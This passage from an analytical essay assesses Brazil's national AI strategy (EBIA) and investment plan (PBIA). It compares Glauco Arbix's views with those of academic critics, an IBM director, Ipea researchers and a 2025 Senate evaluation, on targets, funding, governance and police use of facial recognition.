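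Strickland and Borges reported that in September 2026 the government still had to choose a supplier for the main supercomputer through a competitive tender. Changing a computer's specifications can be sensible when the technology moves this quickly, but more than two years into a plan that ends in 2028, researchers who had been promised one of the world's most powerful machines did not know when they could use it.

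### Arbix's verdict in December 2025

When Arbix finally mentioned EBIA in print, he judged it together with PBIA. Pacheco and colleagues credit Brazil with "positive steps" in a sentence about both the strategy and the plan, which the Senado Federal evaluation also assesses together, but they do not say what either contributed. PBIA has the budget that EBIA lacked, so the praise may be mostly for the plan.

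Arbix had given no known earlier verdict on EBIA, so the sentence is not a change of mind. His tone about federal policy became much warmer after 2021, but by then a different government was in office and had committed a good deal more money to AI.

The article announced the Cátedra IA Responsável, a Google-backed chair based at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. The chair's agenda covers ethical and social problems, training and public debate. *Valor Econômico*, the newspaper that ran the article, has a seat on the chair's council.

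In *De olho no futuro*, his speech at the launch on 2 December, Arbix (2025) spoke of Brazil's difficulties in mastering AI and said the country had to learn, absorb and develop it quickly. He gave this as the reason USP had gone to Google. He mentioned neither EBIA nor PBIA.

The partnership fits Arbix's 2021 essay, in which he wanted Brazil to train people and work with those at the frontier. It fits less easily with the ministry's wish to depend less on foreign technology. Arbix told the audience that the chair's team could not design new algorithms but could find people who could. If those people work for Google, Brazilians may gain skills and jobs while the technology still belongs to someone else, an outcome Arbix himself warned about. Pacheco and colleagues mention that Google planned to open an engineering office at a São Paulo research institute in 2026 and hire Brazilians to work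 on its products, but they do not discuss who would own the results.

Arbix does not appear to have assessed either document again in 2026, so his last known verdict came before the government changed its plans for the supercomputer.

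## How other critics and defenders judged the strategy

Most of the people who judged EBIA by name did so long before Arbix. Researchers and lawyers criticized it in 2021, the year it was launched, while an IBM director defended it. The Senate evaluated it later, in 2025, with Marcos Pontes, the minister who had issued the strategy, as rapporteur.

### A letter of intent

Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, soon after the launch, that EBIA looked more like a letter of intent than a practical plan. Both were researchers at the technology and society centre of the FGV law school. They compared the text with two earlier federal policies and with the contributions to the public consultation, including one from their own centre.

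Comparing EBIA with earlier policies is useful because it judges EBIA by a Brazilian standard. The decrees behind the Internet of Things plan (for connected devices) and the national system for digital transformation each created a governance body. EBIA's ordinance only directed the ministry to create such bodies in the future. The digital transformation strategy also had measurable benchmarks for each of its nine axes.

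EBIA's weaker legal instrument explains part of this difference. But Pontes could still have announced a committee of his own at the launch. The lack of indicators is harder to excuse than the lack of a committee, because he needed no decree to publish them.

Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça also objected that some of the strategic actions were really objectives, such as encouraging transparency in AI systems and respect for human rights and diversity. During the consultation, the technology industry association Brasscom had pointed the ministry to Singapore's AI framework, which draws good practices from its principles, and the association Data Privacy Brasil had recommended the more detailed Toronto Declaration of 2018. Another action was to make open government data easier to obtain. The two researchers argued that access is only part of the problem, because AI developers also need good-quality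 data in a usable structure.

Seven months after the launch, Magrani's *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) gave a longer list of what was missing: targets, concrete action plans, indicators, deadlines, periodic reviews, assigned responsibilities and governance bodies. Magrani also found nothing on how Brazil would pay for the strategy. He conceded that nothing in the text was wrong, but thought it was mostly a collage of international analysis with very little strategy.

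Magrani relied on his own reading as a technology lawyer, and one of his comparisons is weak. He considered the AI regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 far more robust than EBIA. But the proposal was a draft law imposing duties on those who supply and use AI, whereas EBIA was meant to promote the technology. A country can want both, and a good law would not set the targets he found lacking in EBIA.

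His other comparison, with the Internet of Things plan, was popular among critics. Fabro Steibel, executive director of the Rio research institute ITS-Rio, told Nunes in May 2021 that the earlier plan was a real strategy, while EBIA gave him no idea where to put resources. But he also acknowledged that the government had not yet carried out the earlier plan effectively. If so, a well-designed plan with its own governance body had still achieved little, and fixing everything on Magrani's list might not have made EBIA work.

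Magrani and the FGV researchers agree that the ministry made poor use of its consultation. The FGV centre and ITS-Rio, for instance, had both made suggestions about who should govern AI. The ministry did not publicly explain which contributions it had accepted or why, so it is hard to tell whether it considered and rejected these proposals or ignored them.

### The case for the defence

Fabio Rua, IBM's director of government relations for Latin America, told Nunes that the strategy had taken too long and could have been better structured, but that "what it has is what it needs to have". He saw it as the start of a long process and expected it to improve.

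Rua agreed with the critics that AI strategy should involve every ministry whose field the technology would change, such as education, labour and agriculture, rather than belong to MCTI alone. They disagreed mostly about how much a first document has to settle. Rua's position is reasonable if the details follow quickly, but the ministry was still looking for ways to build indicators after EBIA's launch.

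IBM also had an interest in good relations with the government. It was paying for part of C4AI, Arbix's research centre, which Rua gave as an example of the Brazil that works. Rua could still be right about EBIA, but he had less reason than an independent researcher to criticise it harshly.

In the same article, Microsoft was optimistic about AI in general, but its comments can hardly be counted as support for the ministry's strategy. A study the company had commissioned estimated that widespread adoption of AI could add between 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points to Brazil's GDP by 2030. Elias Abdala Neto, its public policy director in Brazil, wanted the country to work out how AI could make it more competitive globally.

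Speakers offered a different defence at a hearing on 8 October 2025, recorded in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025). Lucas Costa dos Anjos, from the national data protection agency, said EBIA's axis on legislation and ethics complemented the agency's work. He cited the agency's regulatory sandbox on algorithmic transparency, due to run until the end of 2026. Edson Amaro Júnior, a professor of medicine at USP, said Brazil had clearly benefited from the strategy, though he considered PBIA more focused.

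These speakers valued EBIA as a common reference for public bodies, which it can be without a budget or deadlines. But it is hard to show that EBIA changed what anyone did. The data protection agency gets its powers from the data protection law, and Anjos did not identify anything the agency had done only because of EBIA.

### Did the ministry understand the problem?

In *Exame comparativo das estratégias nacionais de inteligência artificial*, Chiarini and Silveira (2022) compared the official strategies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and South Korea. They examined how the countries defined the problem, the step before setting targets and budgets. The study is Ipea discussion paper 2805, and papers in that series express their authors' views, not the institute's.

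The four South American countries accounted for 84% of the region's GDP in 2020 and 91% of its scientific publications on AI. Chiarini and Silveira added South Korea as a contrast, because it had caught up technologically and become a major exporter of advanced products. They put four questions to each strategy:

- Did the government base it on a study of the problem?
- Did it set out the problem it wanted to address?
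- Did it give data on how the problem had developed?
- Did it explain what changes it expected, in results and impact?

They graded each answer as consistent, moderately consistent, slightly consistent or nonexistent. A yes-or-no grade would not have shown whether a government had offered real evidence about a problem or only mentioned it.

Chiarini and Silveira concluded that the five countries' diagnoses, taken as a group, mostly rested on insufficient and inconsistent evidence, often with unsuitable indicators. The group includes South Korea, which suggests that a country can be strong in technology and still write a weak diagnosis. It would be a mistake to blame Brazil's position in AI on EBIA's diagnosis.

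The study helps assess Arbix's 2021 complaint about documents that lack a precise diagnosis. A figure showing that Brazil has few AI startups does not explain why, or how the proposed actions would produce more. Answering the fourth question requires something closer to that explanation, and it is a better test than counting statistics.

Argentina and Colombia had issued AI strategies in 2019, although Rua told Nunes that Brazil was the only Latin American country with one. Argentina drew up its plan over nine months with more than 400 specialists and 127 organisations. The plan has 79 actions. Some of its targets have numbers, such as ten incubated projects, but others, such as running public campaigns about AI, are only activities. Chiarini and Silveira note this apparent confusion of targets with activities. EBIA's critics objected to a similar mixture of aims and actions, so the problem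 was evidently not peculiar to Brazil.

Another Ipea researcher, Sergio Queiroz, was more direct about EBIA at the October 2025 hearing, where he drew on an Ipea comparison of AI strategies in ten BRICS countries. He compared regulation to the cherry on a cake, which rich countries can discuss at leisure because they have already baked the cake. He praised EBIA's principles but said it barely covered the ingredients, namely computing infrastructure, control over data and firm budgets for research. He thought PBIA was an improvement, and by then he worried more about whether the government would carry it out.

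Queiroz is a little hard on EBIA, given its suggestion about FNDCT, but a suggestion without a sum is hardly a firm budget.

### Policing, race and rights

Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, who were concerned with rights, criticized how the ministry used its sources on police surveillance. For example, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, meant its research to alert readers to governments' use of AI in surveillance, but the ministry used the figures mainly to show how far the technology had spread.

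Another source was a study of facial recognition by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian research organisation. The institute found that the systems had collected detailed data on individuals even before the data protection law, and that video surveillance had a limited effect on crime. Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça object that EBIA does not convey these conclusions clearly. The finding on crime is important because a city needs to know how much safety it would gain when deciding whether to accept the risk of wrongful arrests.

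The ministry acknowledged the risk of racial discrimination, but the researchers complain that it then accepted the spread of facial recognition and left the standards to unnamed "regulatory bodies". This criticism is somewhat unfair, because EBIA's list of actions includes impact reports before agencies start monitoring people. However, EBIA does not say which body should require those reports.

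The federal government later did some of this work. Igor Muniz da Silva, who works on the justice ministry's public security database, told senators that in June 2025 the ministry had issued guidelines on technology in police investigations and intelligence. He presented them as consistent with EBIA, although they came four years after it.

At the same hearing, Fabrício da Mota Alves, president of an association of data governance professionals, argued that anyone stopped by police because of a predictive algorithm should be able to find out how it works. He also asked what permanent means of public participation EBIA provided. None of the eight speakers represented an anti-racism organisation or people whom the police had misidentified.

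Arbix shares the general concern with ethics and inequality, but he does not appear to have criticised police use of facial recognition or EBIA's chapter on public security. When he wrote about what Brazilian technology policy lacked, he focused mainly on researchers and companies and said little about people whose main contact with AI is through police cameras.

### The Senate's evaluation

Senado Federal's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2025) is the final report of the evaluation, although its cover reads "Plano de Trabalho" (work plan). The actual work plan dates from July 2025. According to the official file, Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática n° 7* (2025), Pontes delivered the report on 8 December and the science committee approved it two days later. On 12 December the Senate turned the report's recommendations into a formal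 suggestion to the president and archived the file, which contains no later findings.

Pontes assessed EBIA and PBIA together, as the strategic and executive parts of one national policy. He used nine criteria adapted from a Senate guide to policy evaluation and drew on the official documents, related legislation and two public hearings. He judged eight criteria partly met and the ninth, risk management and internal control, insufficiently met, because he found no systematic method for managing risks and no contingency plans for serious failures.

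Pontes, a former minister, had an obvious conflict of interest in evaluating his own strategy. He called EBIA an important strategic landmark and graded it jointly with PBIA, so it has no grade of its own. But he criticized both. He wrote that EBIA lacked baseline indicators, so nobody could compare Brazil before and after the policy. He found no documented comparison of alternatives in either text, and no formal division of responsibilities between the bodies involved. He also credited PBIA, the work of a government his party opposed, with a more practical diagnosis and a clearer link between spending and expected results.

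His admission about indicators has some credibility because it reflects poorly on his own work as minister. It also confirms much of what Magrani and the FGV researchers wrote in 2021.

Some of the report's findings are less reliable. Pontes wrote that the policy had no quantified targets with deadlines, but EBIA has one for AI in federal services and PBIA has several, including one for training public servants. He also called the applied AI research centres one of the most tangible results of EBIA, but the call for those centres predates the ordinance, so they are better described as part of an existing programme that EBIA incorporated.

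He found no published list of the budget lines that make up the policy, with the amounts authorised and spent each year. Without one, Congress cannot easily tell whether AI funding is new or an old programme under another name. At a second hearing on 22 October, Luis Fernandes, the acting science minister, said that PBIA would not exist if Congress had not barred the government from freezing FNDCT's resources (Senado Federal, *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática*, 2025).

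Fernandes also reported that the Brazilian AI observatory had launched in September 2024, more than three years after EBIA proposed it.

The committee sent the president six recommendations:

- a public dashboard of AI indicators, with figures by region and population group
- funding over several years for the AI centres, tied to their impact
- training at federal institutes and state universities, with priority for poorer regions
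- a permanent body to coordinate the policy across ministries
- rules on auditing algorithms and assessing their impact
- closer links with industrial policy, including incentives for companies that meet ethical standards

The government may have had little interest in repairing EBIA by then. Valadares, the MCTI director, had told the first hearing that the ministry began updating the strategy in 2023, after ChatGPT changed the field, but dropped the update when the president ordered a plan instead. He asked the senators to talk less about EBIA and more about PBIA. So the recommendations are mostly useful for the plan, and the 2021 text was not changed.

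### Where Arbix agrees and differs

The table compares these verdicts with Arbix's general views on technology policy. A dash means the point was not a main part of the assessment.

| | Goals | Budget | Governance | Industrial ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbix, on policy in general | Clear targets and priorities | Stable funding and more research spending | A clearly defined coordinator | Companies that develop technology and compete abroad |
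| Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça | No indicators or deadlines | – | No responsible body | Priority sectors unclear |
| Magrani | No targets, indicators or deadlines | No sources of funding | No assigned responsibilities | Brazil's strengths ignored |
| Rua, in Nunes | Essentials present | – | More ministries needed | A good basis for faster progress in AI |
| Chiarini and Silveira, on five countries | Weak diagnoses | – | – | – |
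| Queiroz, in Senado Federal | Good principles | Research budgets almost absent | – | Infrastructure almost absent |
| Pontes, in Senado Federal, on EBIA and PBIA | Clear aims, weak indicators | Spending hard to trace | No formal division of responsibilities | Closer links with industrial policy needed |

Arbix's views on goals and governance were typical of EBIA's reviewers. He wanted measurable goals and a clear coordinator, and even the strategy's author later came to a similar view.

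Arbix differs more from the others on funding. Magrani asked where the money would come from, while Arbix asks whether companies will believe that it will last. Pontes comes close when he calls for funding over several years, but for research centres. Arbix's most distinctive contribution is to explain why a company might turn down a risky project even when a grant is available, which none of the others does.

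On industry, Magrani starts from what Brazil already does well. He asks how AI could improve farming, where Brazilian technology is advanced, and how the strategy would fit with city governments' plans for smart cities. Arbix cares more about making companies capable of developing technology and exposing them to foreign competition. The two approaches could be combined, for example in a mission on smart farming. But if Brazilian farms only bought foreign AI, they would meet Magrani's aim of using the technology in agriculture without helping Brazilian companies learn to develop it, as Arbix wants.

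André Ponce de Leon de Carvalho, who directs USP's institute of mathematics and computing, is closer to Arbix on skills. At the first hearing, he argued that PBIA spends too much on infrastructure compared with training. He cited the Global AI Index, where Brazil had risen from 35th to 30th overall but fallen from 21st to 26th for talent. He was criticizing PBIA, not EBIA, but he offers a measure of the loss of talent that Arbix's general argument lacks.

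Other critics noticed things that Arbix did not. The FGV researchers showed that the federal government already knew how to write benchmarks for a digital strategy, a more persuasive argument than telling it to imitate a richer country. Arbix proposed a network of AI research groups for large public databases, and Pontes's report identifies a practical obstacle to it. Senado Federal found that many such databases follow different technical standards, have incomplete documentation and cannot easily exchange data. Without money and staff to fix these problems, the network's researchers would probably spend much of their time preparing data.
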